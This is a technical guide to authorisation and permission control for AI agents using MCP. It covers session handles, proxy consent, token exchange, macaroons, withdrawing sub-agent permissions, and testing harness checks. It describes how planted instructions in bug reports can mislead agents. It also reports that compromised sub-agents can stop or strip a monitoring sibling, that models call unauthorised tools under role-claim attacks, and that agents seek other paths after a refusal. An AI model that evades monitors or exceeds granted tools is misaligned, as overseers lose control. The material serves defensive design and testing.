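Under the 2025 version, an MCP server could give the harness a session ID to return with later requests, which let the server connect related requests. This protocol session covered the exchange with one server and was separate from the agent's session. Anyone who obtained a copy of the ID could send it too, so the guidance for that version, also titled *Security Best Practices*, forbids servers from using sessions for authentication.

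A server that checked only the session ID would treat anyone who had it as the user. On services that ran several machines with a shared message queue, if the queue sorted messages by session ID alone, an outsider with the ID could also place a message in the user's stream, including one that led to a changed tool list. The remedy was to file everything under `<user_id>:<session_id>` and take the user ID from the verified token.

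The 2026 revision removes protocol sessions. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as a half-finished bug report, creates a handle and returns it in a tool result. The model then passes the handle back as an ordinary argument. The protocol's maintainers report in their release announcement that this works better than hidden session state because the model can carry the handle from one tool to another.

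This also puts the handle in the model's context, so it can end up in saved conversations and in instructions to sub-agents. Servers must not accept possession of a handle as authentication, and should store each handle under the user it belongs to.

Each request must now state its protocol version and the client's capabilities (the protocol features it supports). A server must not fill in missing details from an earlier request on the same connection. Requests from a parent agent and its sub-agent can arrive mixed together on one connection, so the server can't use the connection to tell them apart. If both agents also use the same token, the server has no reliable way to tell their requests apart.

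### Consent when the server is a proxy

Some MCP servers act as proxies that pass requests on to another company's service. Such a proxy often uses the same client ID at that service for every harness that calls it. After the user approves the proxy once, the service may record the approval in a browser cookie and skip the consent page next time.

The flaw arises if the proxy also lets any program register as a new client without asking the user to approve each one. Suppose the user once approved access from their code editor. A stranger then registers a program with the proxy and gets the user to open a link. The service recognises the proxy, finds the cookie and doesn't ask for consent again, so the stranger's program gets access to the user's account. The user had agreed to the editor, but the service recorded consent for the whole proxy. The proxy is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

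The missing check is the proxy's own consent page for each client. Model Context Protocol requires the proxy to:

- keep a list of the client IDs that each user has approved, and check it before contacting the service
- show the client's name, the scopes it wants and the address that will receive the code
- compare that address exactly with the registered one, without wildcards
- set the cookie that tracks the request only after the user has approved it

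The last point is easy to get wrong. If the proxy sets the cookie when it displays the page, a malicious link can skip the page and still produce a request that looks approved.

### What clients declare and what servers verify

The consent page is only useful if the client's name on it is right. Many Model Context Protocol (MCP) clients used to get their client ID through dynamic registration, in which a program describes itself to the authorisation server and receives an ID. An earlier MCP proposal recommended Client ID Metadata Documents instead and made dynamic registration optional. The 2026 revision deprecates dynamic registration, but it still works, and the project's policy is to keep deprecated features for at least twelve months before removing them.

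When a client uses a metadata document, its client ID is the document's web address. The document contains the client's name and the addresses to which the authorisation server may send codes. The authorisation server fetches the document, confirms that the ID inside matches the document's address, and checks that the requested destination is one of those listed. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends that a harness first use an ID arranged with the authorisation server in advance, then a metadata document, and dynamic registration only if neither is available.

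A client's metadata document proves control of a web domain. That is enough for a web application, but a coding agent on a laptop usually receives its authorisation code at a localhost address, and the document can't show which local program is listening there. Another program can present the real agent's client ID and listen for the code on a localhost port, while the user sees the real agent's name. The authorisation server must therefore clearly show the user where the code will be sent, and should add a warning when a client lists only localhost addresses.

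| Detail | Who supplies it | What anyone verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Program name and version in a request | The client | Nothing |
| Supported features in a request | The client | Nothing, though they grant no permissions |
| Client name in a metadata document | The owner of the web domain | That the document came from that domain |
| Localhost destination | The client | That the document permits it, but not which program is listening |
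| User's identity | The user, by signing in | The authorisation server checks the login |
| Recipient, scopes and expiry of a token | The authorisation server | The MCP server checks them on every request |

The program name is optional even in the 2026 version. The Model Context Protocol's draft specification describes it as self-reported and advises against using it for security decisions. If a server relies only on this field to restrict a tool to "Claude Code", any program that sends that name can call the tool.

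#### Checking the issuer

A harness may deal with dozens of authorisation servers, and a malicious one could try to make the harness send it a code that an honest server issued. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the harness would send its PKCE secret along with the code.

Under the 2026 revision, the harness records which authorisation server it expects before it opens the browser. When the code comes back with an issuer's name, the harness must compare that name with the recorded one and stop if they differ. It must also stop if the name is missing and the server has announced that it always includes it. But authorisation servers are only advised to include their names, so if a server sends no name and hasn't announced that it will, the harness continues without the check.

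The revision also ties client credentials (the ID and any secret that identify the harness) to the authorisation server that issued them. The harness must store them under that issuer and never use them with another. The Agentic AI Foundation describes this as reinforcing an existing rule. If the tracker names a different authorisation server than before, a harness with prearranged credentials should report an error. A metadata document avoids this problem because the same ID works across authorisation servers.

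### How far deployed servers lag behind

MCP makes authorisation optional, so a server with no login can still follow the specification. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, 2026) found widespread weaknesses, many of which could leak sensitive data or let an attacker take over an account, and led to nine CVE numbers. According to Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026), the study identified 7,973 live remote servers, of which 40.55% (about 3,200) exposed tools without authentication. Some of these may offer only public information, such as product documentation, for which a login would add little.

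An internet scan had similar results. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026 and reports that many run without authentication. The total passed 21,000 by 6 May, but Censys had started scanning only on 24 April, so much of the increase may come from better coverage.

Both measurements predate the July revision, so they can't show how many servers have adopted it. Adoption seems likely to be slow, however. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* explains that the official TypeScript library keeps using the 2025 protocol until a developer opts in. The new authorisation checks are separate options, so a harness can support the 2026 protocol without checking the issuer, or check the issuer when connecting to a server that uses the 2025 protocol.

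Anthropic was still rolling out support for the new MCP version to Claude products on release day, according to its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Some servers run both the old and new models. pgEdge's *MCP Specification Compliance* lists four older versions alongside the new one, and pgEdge's server answers each request under the model that the request uses. So teams will need the rules for session IDs for some time.

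### Giving a sub-agent less access than its parent

At minute 20 the parent starts the sub-agent that investigates the failing test. The sub-agent needs to read the customer's bug reports for one project, `payments`. The parent's token lets it read and write issues in every project the user can see.

The simplest method is to let the sub-agent use the parent's token. The harness can still refuse calls that the sub-agent's rules don't allow, and the sub-agent can't bypass this check if the harness never gives it the token. This is reasonable when both agents run under one harness. But the tracker checks only the parent's permissions, so a mistake in the harness can expose all of them. If the sub-agent runs on another machine and holds the token itself, it can do anything the parent's permissions allow.

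#### Token exchange

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard also known as RFC 8693, define a request for trading one token for another. To get a token for the sub-agent, the harness sends the authorisation server:

- the parent's token, as the subject token, which establishes the user on whose behalf the work happens
- a token that identifies the sub-agent, as the actor token
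- the MCP server's address and the scope it wants

Suppose that the tracker offers scopes for single projects, such as `issues:read:payments`. The authorisation server checks both tokens and issues a new one:

| Field | Parent's token | Sub-agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| User | `user-52` | `user-52` |
| Recipient | The tracker's MCP server | The tracker's MCP server |
| Scope | `issues:read issues:write` | `issues:read:payments` |
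| Actor | None | `test-investigator` |
| Expiry | Minute 72 | Minute 30 |

The `act` field names the sub-agent, so the tracker's log can show that `test-investigator` read an issue for `user-52`. If the harness leaves out the actor token, the new token may look as if the user were acting directly. When one sub-agent starts another, the field can list the whole chain of actors, but only the current actor counts in access decisions.

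The tracker then handles the sub-agent's requests as follows:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Read an issue in `payments` at minute 22 | Allowed |
| Comment on that issue | Refused, because the scope is read-only |
| Read an issue in `accounts` | Refused, because the scope covers one project |
| Read an issue in `payments` at minute 31 | Refused, because the token has expired |
| Use the token at another MCP server | Refused, because the recipient differs |

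RFC 8693 doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one, so the authorisation server has to enforce that itself, with the same subset condition that applies to a child's tool calls. The server needs a rule that `issues:read` includes every project, because `issues:read:payments` doesn't appear in the parent's token and a text comparison wouldn't find it. The request has no field for a lifetime, so the ten-minute lifetime must come from the server's policy.

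The actor's name is only as reliable as its source. A sub-agent that exists for a few minutes rarely has its own account, so the harness will probably attest to its identity, and the authorisation server then relies on the harness to name the right sub-agent.

Many authorisation servers may not offer RFC 8693, because MCP's authorisation text doesn't list it among the standards it builds on. The harness can also undo the restriction by accident, because MCP's guidance is that a client acting for a user should request a wider token when a server reports a missing scope. The TypeScript library's setting for this is `onInsufficientScope: 'reauthorize'`. For a sub-agent, the harness should handle the error itself and report it to the parent.

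#### Macaroons

With token exchange, the parent needs the authorisation server's help each time it starts a sub-agent. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, describe a token that its holder can restrict without contacting anyone. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a signature. The issuer has a secret key *K* and computes the first signature from the identifier:

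σ<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

To add a caveat *c<sub>i</sub>*, the holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

σ<sub>i</sub> = HMAC(σ<sub>i−1</sub>, *c<sub>i</sub>*)

For the sub-agent, the harness adds three caveats to the parent's macaroon:

1. `operation = read`
2. `project = payments`
3. `time < minute 30`

The agent gives the sub-agent the identifier, the caveats and σ<sub>3</sub>, but keeps the earlier signatures to itself. The tracker has *K*, so it can recompute the chain and compare the result with σ<sub>3</sub>. It allows a request only if the two match and every caveat holds.

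The sub-agent can't remove the time limit, because it would need σ<sub>2</sub>, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from σ<sub>3</sub>. Adding `operation = write` wouldn't help either. A request would then have to be a read and a write at once, so the tracker would refuse everything. Each new caveat *c* can only shrink the set of permitted requests:

*allowed*(*M* with *c*) = *allowed*(*M*) ∩ {requests that satisfy *c*}

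A macaroon's construction therefore guarantees the subset condition that an authorisation server has to enforce for token exchange. However, the tracker must issue macaroons, since a harness can't turn an ordinary token into one. The verifier needs the secret key and must reject any macaroon with a caveat it doesn't recognise. A macaroon is also still a bearer secret, and a caveat that names the sub-agent records only what the parent wrote.

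| | Shared token | Token exchange | Macaroon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit that the tracker enforces | The parent's full access | Whatever the authorisation server grants | The parent's access, less the caveats |
| Extra request for each sub-agent | None | One | None |
| Name in the tracker's log | The user | The user and the sub-agent | The user, and any name in a caveat |
| New support needed | None | In the authorisation server | Wherever tokens are issued and checked |

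Token exchange is the better choice for an organisation that already runs an authorisation server and needs a record of which agent did what. Macaroons suit a service that starts many short-lived sub-agents and controls both ends of the connection. If a remote server supports neither, the user can sign in a second time and approve only `issues:read`. This adds a prompt and doesn't restrict the token to one project, but the sub-agent can't use the token to change anything.

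### Work on delegation standards

Several groups are trying to adapt OAuth for agents. In a 2025 IETF draft, *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, Senarath and Dissanayaka propose naming the agent in the original consent request. The user would then see which agent is requesting access, and the resulting token would record both the user and the agent. Like the draft on signing tools, it is an individual proposal.

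With Cross App Access, an administrator decides which applications may connect to which services, so employees no longer approve each connection themselves, according to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026). This could help an unattended session, which has nobody to complete step 5, but it doesn't narrow what a parent agent gives its sub-agent.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (OpenID Foundation, 2025) argues that agents should act under explicit delegation, with tokens that identify both the user and the agent, instead of impersonating the user. It describes chains of delegation between agents as an open problem, because permissions should shrink at every step and ordinary OAuth tokens don't guarantee that.

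In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue for attenuation, which means that an agent that delegates part of its task should pass on only the permissions that part needs, so that one compromised agent at the end of a chain can't endanger the whole system. They suggest enforcing this with macaroon-style tokens. The paper proposes a framework but doesn't test it, so it offers no evidence on how much damage attenuation would prevent or how often it would block legitimate work.

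That second drawback could be significant. If the bug in `payments` turns out to come from `accounts`, the sub-agent has to stop and request another token. The parent can supply one quickly, but if it approves every request automatically, the narrow token gives little protection against a sub-agent misled by planted text. As with a new tool, the harness should ask the user before granting access to a project that the original task didn't mention.

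## Changing and withdrawing permissions during a session

At minute 30 of the code-review session, the user withdraws `run_tests`, perhaps because a test file contains code nobody on the team recognises. The parent agent loses the tool at its next call. The sub-agent has had the tool since minute 20 and may be running tests at that moment. Whether it can start another run depends on where the harness looks up the sub-agent's permissions.

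### Copies and live lookups

The sub-agent got `read_file` and `run_tests` by intersection, because both were on its own list, *C*, and among its parent's permissions, *P*. A harness can store this result when the sub-agent starts and check later calls against the copy. Or it can store only *C* and work out the intersection again at every call. If *P*(*t*) is the set of tools the parent may use at minute *t*, the sub-agent may use:

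- *C* ∩ *P*(20) with a copy
- *C* ∩ *P*(*t*) with a live lookup

At minute 30, `run_tests` is no longer in *P*. A sub-agent with copied permissions can still use `run_tests` and `read_file`, while one whose permissions are looked up live can use only `read_file`. The harness checks every call in both cases, but it checks the first sub-agent's calls against permissions copied ten minutes earlier.

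Copies have the advantage of working when the sub-agent runs on a machine that can't reach the parent's harness, and they leave an exact record of what the sub-agent was allowed to do. A live lookup needs a connection to the current policy. If that connection fails, the harness has to refuse calls, because otherwise anyone able to cut the connection could keep the old permissions in effect.

A live lookup can also add permissions. The sub-agent's list still contains `web_fetch` and `deploy`. If the user gives the parent `deploy` at minute 40, the sub-agent gets it too, even if the user has forgotten that the sub-agent exists.

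### Whether changes reach running sub-agents

In Claude Code, a user can probably withdraw a permission from a running sub-agent by adding a deny rule. Anthropic states that deny rules in the settings apply to the main conversation and to sub-agents. In auto mode, each action of a running sub-agent goes through the same rules as the parent's actions. A deny rule added at minute 30 should therefore block the sub-agent's next test run, but Anthropic doesn't explicitly confirm this for a sub-agent that is already running. Editing the sub-agent's definition file wouldn't affect the running sub-agent, because the change applies only from the next delegation.

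Since version 2.1.234, Claude Code no longer waits for the current turn to finish before running the `/permissions` command. Before that, an agent in a long turn could make many more calls under the old rules after the user entered the command.

Anthropic has also tightened the rules for permission modes since July. A sub-agent now stays in plan mode while the main conversation is in plan mode, whatever mode its file specifies, unless it belongs to an agent team. Since version 2.1.267, a sub-agent's file can no longer turn on `bypassPermissions` when the main conversation is in the default mode.

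When Codex starts a sub-agent, it applies the parent's current sandbox and approval choices, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether later changes reach sub-agents that are already running. Changes to the rules about shell commands can reach them. OpenAI's *fix(subagents) share execpolicy by default*, a change to Codex's source code that a third-party site has copied, makes parent and child share one set of command rules in memory if both load their rules from the same places. Otherwise the child loads its own. The change includes a test in which an approval the user saves for the child also applies to the parent, but no test of withdrawing an approval.

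OpenClaw rebuilds its fixed restrictions on sub-agents at every turn, but it uses a stored record that may be out of date. According to OpenClaw, existing sub-agents keep their recorded policy, so a tool that the user removes from the parent agent may remain available to its sub-agents.

OpenClaw checks delegation grants live. If an administrator withdraws a `delegateToolsTo` grant, OpenClaw rejects pending actions that depended on it before they take effect, but it doesn't reverse actions that have already started.

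### Should a child's permissions be immutable?

In the permission registry that Cai and colleagues propose, nobody can change a child's entry after registration. They give three reasons: there is no way to modify entries that an attacker could misuse, the proof that a child never exceeds its role stays valid for the child's whole life, and the limit doesn't depend on what a language model decides later.

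The drawback is that the child keeps `run_tests` after minute 30, although its parent no longer has it, which breaks the registry's subset condition. The only remedy is to stop the child and start a new one with fewer tools. That is acceptable for a sub-agent that runs for two minutes, but one that has worked for an hour loses its progress.

A less rigid rule lets permissions shrink at any time but never grow without fresh approval. Let *Q* be the set of tools the child may use, starting as *C* ∩ *P*(20). Whenever the parent's permissions change, the harness computes

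*Q*<sub>new</sub> = *Q*<sub>old</sub> ∩ *P*(*t*)

A tool that leaves *Q* returns only if the user approves it for this particular child. The table compares the three methods:

| Minute | Event | Copy | Live lookup | Shrink-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The child starts | `read_file`, `run_tests` | `read_file`, `run_tests` | `read_file`, `run_tests` |
| 30 | The user withdraws `run_tests` | `read_file`, `run_tests` | `read_file` | `read_file` |
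| 40 | The user gives the parent `deploy` | `read_file`, `run_tests` | `read_file`, `deploy` | `read_file` |
| 50 | The user gives `run_tests` back to the parent | `read_file`, `run_tests` | `read_file`, `run_tests`, `deploy` | `read_file`, until the user approves more |

The same rule applies to complete calls, including their arguments, so it also covers a user restricting `edit_file` to one folder. If an administrator has made a separate grant for this parent and child, the harness adds that grant to *P*(*t*) while the grant is in effect.

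The rule keeps most of what Cai and colleagues wanted from immutability. Their proof gives an upper limit on the child's access, and removing tools can't push access above that limit. Ordinary code can compute the intersection, so no model has to make a judgement. However, the rule makes entries modifiable again, so a misled agent could remove tools from an agent that monitors it. Only the user, an administrator and the harness should therefore be able to withdraw permissions directly.

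Parts of this rule already exist in products. OpenClaw doesn't give new grants to existing children, so an administrator has to create a new child to receive one. In Claude Code, a user can block the file tools from reading outside the working directories, and the block applies at once in every permission mode. To lift it, the user has to remove the setting from every settings file that contains it and then restart each running session. A Claude Code session also can't enter `bypassPermissions` mode unless the user enabled that mode at launch.

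"Fresh approval" is the weak part of the rule. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic uses this figure to argue for replacing many prompts with a classifier, and most of the requests were probably harmless. Still, if a harness prompts every time a child could regain a tool, users will mostly approve automatically. The harness should prompt only when the child tries to use the tool.

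An approval should apply only to the sub-agent that asked for it. In Claude Code, if a background sub-agent triggers a permission prompt and the user chooses an answer that lasts beyond that call, the answer applies to the whole session, including the main conversation. Codex can also pass a sub-agent's saved approval up to its parent. This reduces the number of prompts, but a user who meant to give permission to one sub-agent also gives it to the parent.

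Applying the rule strictly would also cause needless prompts after a temporary restriction. Claude Code drops broad allow rules, such as one for every shell command, when a session enters auto mode, and restores them when the session leaves it. The user hasn't withdrawn those approvals. A harness can record such a restriction as a suspension with a stated end, and require fresh approval only after a real withdrawal.

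### What a withdrawal can miss

Even a live lookup affects only calls that the harness has yet to check. Several other things can keep a withdrawn permission in use.

If the user withdraws permission for a tool while a call to it is running, the harness has to decide whether to let the call finish. For `run_tests`, it should stop the test program and every process that program started, since the user may have withdrawn the tool because of what the tests do. Stopping `deploy` halfway could leave the live servers running a mixture of two versions, so that tool needs its own procedure for cancelling or completing a release. In Claude Code, a background sub-agent can leave a shell command running after the sub-agent's turn ends, so the harness has to find these processes separately.

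**Queued calls.** The harness should check a queued call again just before running it. One way is to give the policy a version number that goes up with every change and to store the current number with each call when it is approved. If the policy's number has changed since then, the earlier approval no longer counts. The tool runner from the one-time authorisation example already checks the current policy, but this works only if the withdrawal reaches the runner.

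Claude Code handles one version of this problem well. If the user switches permission modes while the auto-mode classifier is still checking an action, Claude Code discards the verdict if the action wouldn't have gone to the classifier under the new mode. It then prompts the user or, in `dontAsk` mode, refuses the action. Cancelled work can also restart by accident. Anthropic's release notes list a fix for background sessions that reran a cancelled turn.

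**Cached approvals.** In Claude Code, one "don't ask again" answer to a compound shell command can save up to five separate rules. Adding a deny rule is the quickest way to override them. The user should then delete the old allow rules, because they take effect again if somebody removes the deny rule. `/permissions` lists each rule and the file it comes from.

A restriction stated only in the conversation is less reliable. In auto mode, the classifier applies an instruction such as "don't push" by rereading it from the conversation on each check. The restriction can therefore be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and the message drops out. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

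A resumed session should load the current policy, not the one in force when it stopped. Claude Code keeps sub-agent transcripts for 30 days by default, and a resumed sub-agent keeps the tool set from its first run. A deny rule is therefore a safer way to withdraw a tool than a change to the sub-agent's tool list.

**Unexpired tokens.** Suppose that the user withdraws access to the customer's issue tracker at minute 25. The harness can refuse further calls immediately. But if a sub-agent on another machine holds its own token, it can keep using the tracker until the token expires at minute 30. With the parent's token, it could continue until minute 72. Without revocation, the exposure lasts for

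*t*<sub>expiry</sub> − *t*<sub>withdrawal</sub>

which is 5 minutes for the narrow token and 47 for the parent's. Asking the authorisation server to revoke a token shortens this only if the tracker finds out about the revocation. A server that checks just the signature and expiry date will continue to accept the token. The harness should also revoke exchanged tokens individually, since revoking the parent's token may not affect them.

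### Withdrawing access from a tree of agents

Suppose that the sub-agent has started two children of its own. If the harness clears the lowest agents first, an agent above them can start a replacement that still has `run_tests`. The harness should work from the top down:

1. Record the withdrawal in the session policy and raise its version number. From this moment, every live check refuses the tool.
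2. Stop agents in the affected part of the tree from starting or resuming other agents.
3. Go through the tree from parent to child and remove the tool from every stored copy. Include agents whose parents have already finished.
4. Cancel queued calls and open approval prompts for the tool. A user who answers an old prompt shouldn't accidentally restore it.
5. Revoke any tokens that the agents hold for the tool, and close connections that exist only for it.
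6. Stop running calls or let them finish, according to the tool's own procedure.
7. Confirm that every agent's harness has the new version number, then allow new agents to start again.

The policy change has to come before the token revocation, because an agent that loses its token while the old policy is in force could request another. In an emergency, such as an agent deleting files, step 6 should immediately follow step 2.

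If a remote agent doesn't confirm the withdrawal, the harness should assume that the agent still has the tool until its token expires. The result shown to the user should include this, for example "Withdrawn from three agents, one not responding", instead of just saying that the withdrawal succeeded.

Step 3 requires a record of which agent started which, and each agent's entry has to be kept after that agent finishes. In some non-interactive Claude Code runs, a nested sub-agent can continue after the sub-agent that started it has finished. If the harness deleted the parent's entry at that point, it could miss the child.

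### Withdrawn information

Withdrawing a tool doesn't remove what an agent has read. Suppose a parent agent reads a bug report with a planted instruction and starts a sub-agent with a full copy of its context. A minute later, the user notices the instruction and has it removed from the parent's context, but it remains in the sub-agent's copy.

Cai and colleagues describe this as a stale snapshot. A child agent keeps using its parent's memory as it was when the child started, even after the parent's memory changes. The child therefore also misses useful corrections, such as when the user later tells the parent to leave a certain folder alone. In OpenClaw, the model also chooses whether to save information in the conversation or in permanent storage, so an agent that checks only one of them can miss an update.

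Giving each sub-agent its own short prompt reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Cai and colleagues found that Hermes and Agent Zero, which start sub-agents this way, also cannot pass a later correction to a sub-agent that is already working.

Their proposed remedy is a revision log, a shared list to which the system can add entries but from which nobody can delete them. Each entry contains an operation (`update` or `revoke`), the identifier of a piece of context and a time. Before a child acts on a piece of context *c*, it checks the log:

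*c* is valid if the log has no `revoke` entry for it with *t* > *t*<sub>0</sub>

In the example, the parent would add a `revoke` entry for the planted instruction. The sub-agent would still have the text but would be supposed to ignore it.

Cai and colleagues also apply the log to their experiment in which the main agent recorded a file as safe after a sub-agent had changed it. The harness would log the sub-agent's change as an `update`, and the main agent would have to read the file again before recording its result. But the formula above checks only for `revoke` entries, so it would miss this change. An implementation has to check for both kinds of entry, and it should use the time the agent last read the item instead of the time it started.

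Who performs the check matters more, because an agent that has to consult the log itself may not do so, or may ignore the result, if it has absorbed a malicious instruction. Cai and colleagues suggest a stronger design in which the harness checks the log whenever an agent tries to write or commit something, and refuses if the action relies on an outdated version. This is practical for files, because the harness can compare version numbers. It is much harder for text, because a sub-agent's summary of the planted instruction no longer has the original's identifier.

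Cai and colleagues didn't measure how many stale actions the log would catch or how often it would interrupt legitimate work. Until someone does, the safer response to a planted instruction is to stop every sub-agent that received it and start again from a clean prompt. The parent agent can make an ordinary correction by sending a message. Claude Code sub-agents accept these messages from the agent that launched them, but Anthropic specifies that no agent's message can approve a pending request or change permission settings.

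### Who may stop a sub-agent

The user and the harness should always be able to stop any agent. Among the agents, Cai and colleagues give this power to the main agent and to the direct parent of the agent being stopped. Under their formula, a parent other than the main agent can stop only its own children, but in their explanation of the formula, it can stop all its descendants.

The broader version is better. A parent that stops its child but can't stop the child's children leaves them working for an agent that no longer exists. The harness can enforce a simple condition:

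*a* may stop *b* only if *a* is an ancestor of *b*

When an agent stops another, the harness should stop everything below it as well, unless the parent explicitly takes over the remaining work.

Siblings have no such responsibility for each other. In the experiment with the Bitcoin agents, the sub-agent that ended its sibling's work had no role in supervising it and was following an instruction typed into its own conversation. If the sibling had been checking that sub-agent's output for signs of manipulation, the instruction would have removed the check. Cai and colleagues add that a compromised agent could then use its tools to take over the work of the agent it had stopped.

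There is a reasonable case for sometimes letting a sub-agent stop a sibling, since one that sees another deleting the wrong files could prevent damage by acting at once. Cai and colleagues would suspend such a request and send it to the shared parent for a decision, but they let an administrator override this default for particular agents. For example, a dedicated monitoring agent could have the power to stop certain named siblings. If the target is a monitor, the decision should go to the user, because the parent may have read the same malicious text as the agent making the request.

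In Claude Code, background sub-agents keep `TaskStop`, a tool that can stop running tasks, but Anthropic doesn't specify whether they can use it on a sibling. A team that relies on one sub-agent to monitor another should remove `TaskStop` from the monitored agent's tools, in case it can stop the monitor.

Whether a message can restart a stopped sub-agent also depends on who stopped it. If Claude did, a later message can restart it, including one from another sub-agent that has the messaging tool. If the user did, Claude Code blocks Claude's messages to the sub-agent until the user resumes it. A user who wants a sub-agent to stay stopped is therefore better off stopping it in the task list than asking Claude to do it.

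## Testing that the checks hold

Anyone deciding whether to accept a deployment needs to see its checks block actual calls, because a settings file shows only what its author intended. The test below covers five changes to a session: a changed tool, a new server, a plugin or settings file, a sub-agent and a resumption. After each change, the tester makes four calls that should fail, for a total of 20 cases.

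### Twenty calls that should fail

The tester works on a copy of the deployment with the same versions, settings, managed rules and sandbox, but with harmless tools. The test version of `deploy` only writes the time and the call's identifier to a file that the agent can't reach. The tester needs this file because a refusal message doesn't prove that the tool didn't run. A faulty harness could run it and then report an error.

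The tester uses the policy from the code-review session, with some additions. The policy lets `edit_file` change files only in `src` and the issue tracker's tools access only the project `payments`, and it denies the tracker's `delete_issue` and `create_webhook`. In Claude Code, the tester can write the project limit as a deny rule for `accounts`, because Anthropic (2026) added deny and ask rules that match a tool's input parameters.

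| Addition | Denied tool | Allowed tool, forbidden argument | Replayed approval | Call after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed tool | `delete_issue`, after its server relabels it as read-only | `add_comment` in `accounts`, after a new schema accepts that project | Approval of the old `add_comment`, used for the new version | `add_comment`, withdrawn before the server announces another change |
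| New server | `create_webhook` | `read_issue` in `accounts` | Approval of a tool with the same name on the old server | `read_issue`, after the user withdraws the server but before the connection closes |
| Plugin or settings file | `web_fetch`, after a settings file adds an allow rule for it | `edit_file` outside `src`, after a plugin's hook approves it | Approval of a hook, used after its script changes | The plugin's own tool, after the user removes the plugin |
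| Sub-agent | `web_fetch`, which its definition file lists | `edit_file` outside `src` | The parent's approval for one `git_commit` | `run_tests`, withdrawn from the parent |
| Resumed session | `edit_file`, in a session that stopped in plan mode | `run_tests` on a folder that the user excluded during the break | A `git_commit` approval used before the break | `run_tests`, withdrawn just before the break |

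The sub-agent also needs a call to `deploy`, which no rule mentions, to catch a harness that only subtracts denied tools.

| Addition | Expected result | Log entry that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed tool | The harness suspends the tool until somebody approves the new definition, and existing denials still apply | Server, tool name, approved hash, new hash and decision |
| New server | No approval carries over from the old server, and the limits on arguments apply | The server's configured address or command, the rule that refused the call and the policy version |
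| Plugin or settings file | The old rules stay in force until somebody approves the new ones | Hashes of the file and every script it calls, the approver, and the policy version before and after |
| Sub-agent | The harness refuses anything it would refuse the parent | The parent's identifier, the tools requested, the tools granted and the rule that refused the call |
| Resumed session | The current policy applies, and a used approval stays used | The policy version loaded on resumption, the approval's identifier and an execution count of 1 |

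A case passes if the tool doesn't run and the log records the expected reason. For a changed tool or hook, the harness may prompt the user instead of refusing. The tester then leaves the prompt unanswered, and the tool must not run.

The tester should send one permitted call through each added tool, plugin or sub-agent before sending the four forbidden calls. Otherwise, a broken connection would look as if the policy had refused every forbidden call. The reason in the log can also be wrong. In *Codex CLI 0.125.0-alpha.3 cancels MCP tool calls under read-only/workspace-write sandbox*, a user reports that Codex stopped calls to read-only tools and gave "user cancelled MCP tool call" as the reason. The report is unconfirmed, but a tester who counted only refusals would have recorded those calls as evidence that the policy worked.

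Replayed approvals need two tests. The first, simpler test sends the same one-time authorisation twice. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a replay that this would miss. When an agent retries, delegates or resumes after a crash, the harness may issue a fresh single-use token for an approval it has already used. Both tokens are valid, so the action runs twice on one approval. For the second test, the tester should interrupt the harness after an approved `git_commit`, let it recover, and check that the execution count is still 1.

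### Leaving the model out of the test

If a tester asks the agent to deploy something and the agent declines, the tester still doesn't know whether the harness would have blocked the deployment. The check may be missing, and the agent may attempt the deployment when given a different prompt or run on next month's model.

In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) measured how unreliable such refusals are. Even when the prompt listed the permitted tools, models called unauthorised ones in 4% to 37% of cases, depending on the model. In the worst attacks, the attacker claimed a senior role, such as chief financial officer, and the rate reached 96% with frontier models. Uppala's remedy is a proxy that removes unauthorised tools from the list the model receives, which brings the rate to zero by design. That figure covers only what a model selects from its list, so the tester has to call a hidden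 tool by name to find out whether the proxy also blocks it.

The model's written reply is also poor evidence that the checks hold. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found that a model can write safe text and still make unsafe tool calls, so a tester has to look at the calls.

The tester can replace the model with a short program that returns a fixed tool request. The harness checks this request as it would one from a model. The test has no model fees and uses the same request every time.

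When the harness passes calls to a separate tool runner, the tester should also send the probes directly to the runner, each with a valid one-time authorisation made with a test key. Without one, the request would fail for that reason alone, and the tester couldn't tell whether the runner also checks the current policy. For the same reason, each probe should break only one rule.

The sandbox needs its own tests. In OpenAI's Codex, `codex sandbox linux` followed by any command runs that command under the sandbox without involving a model, so a tester can try a network connection or a write outside the project folder. The macOS version can also log what the sandbox denied.

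### One failure or sixty runs

A rule that compares a tool's name with a list gives the same answer every time. If one of the 20 cases fails on such a rule, the tester can reject the deployment without rerunning the case. A pass shows only that the rule handles that case, on that version and with those settings. Withdrawals are harder to test because the result can depend on timing, so the tester should make calls before, during and after the change.

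Other checks, such as the auto-mode classifier in Claude Code, depend on a model. Anthropic's *v2.1.178* release extended that classifier to sub-agents before they start. The agent's behaviour after a refusal also varies. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another path when a user denies a request. Testing these checks and the agent's response to a refusal requires repeated runs.

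Suppose that a classifier wrongly allows a certain kind of call with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

To find the highest rate that 60 clean runs can't rule out at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/60</sup> ≈ 0.049

A classifier that fails about once in 20 attempts would still pass such a test 5% of the time. Stronger claims need many more runs:

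| Clean runs | True failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The runs must be independent and resemble real use. Sixty repetitions of one prompt measure that prompt only.

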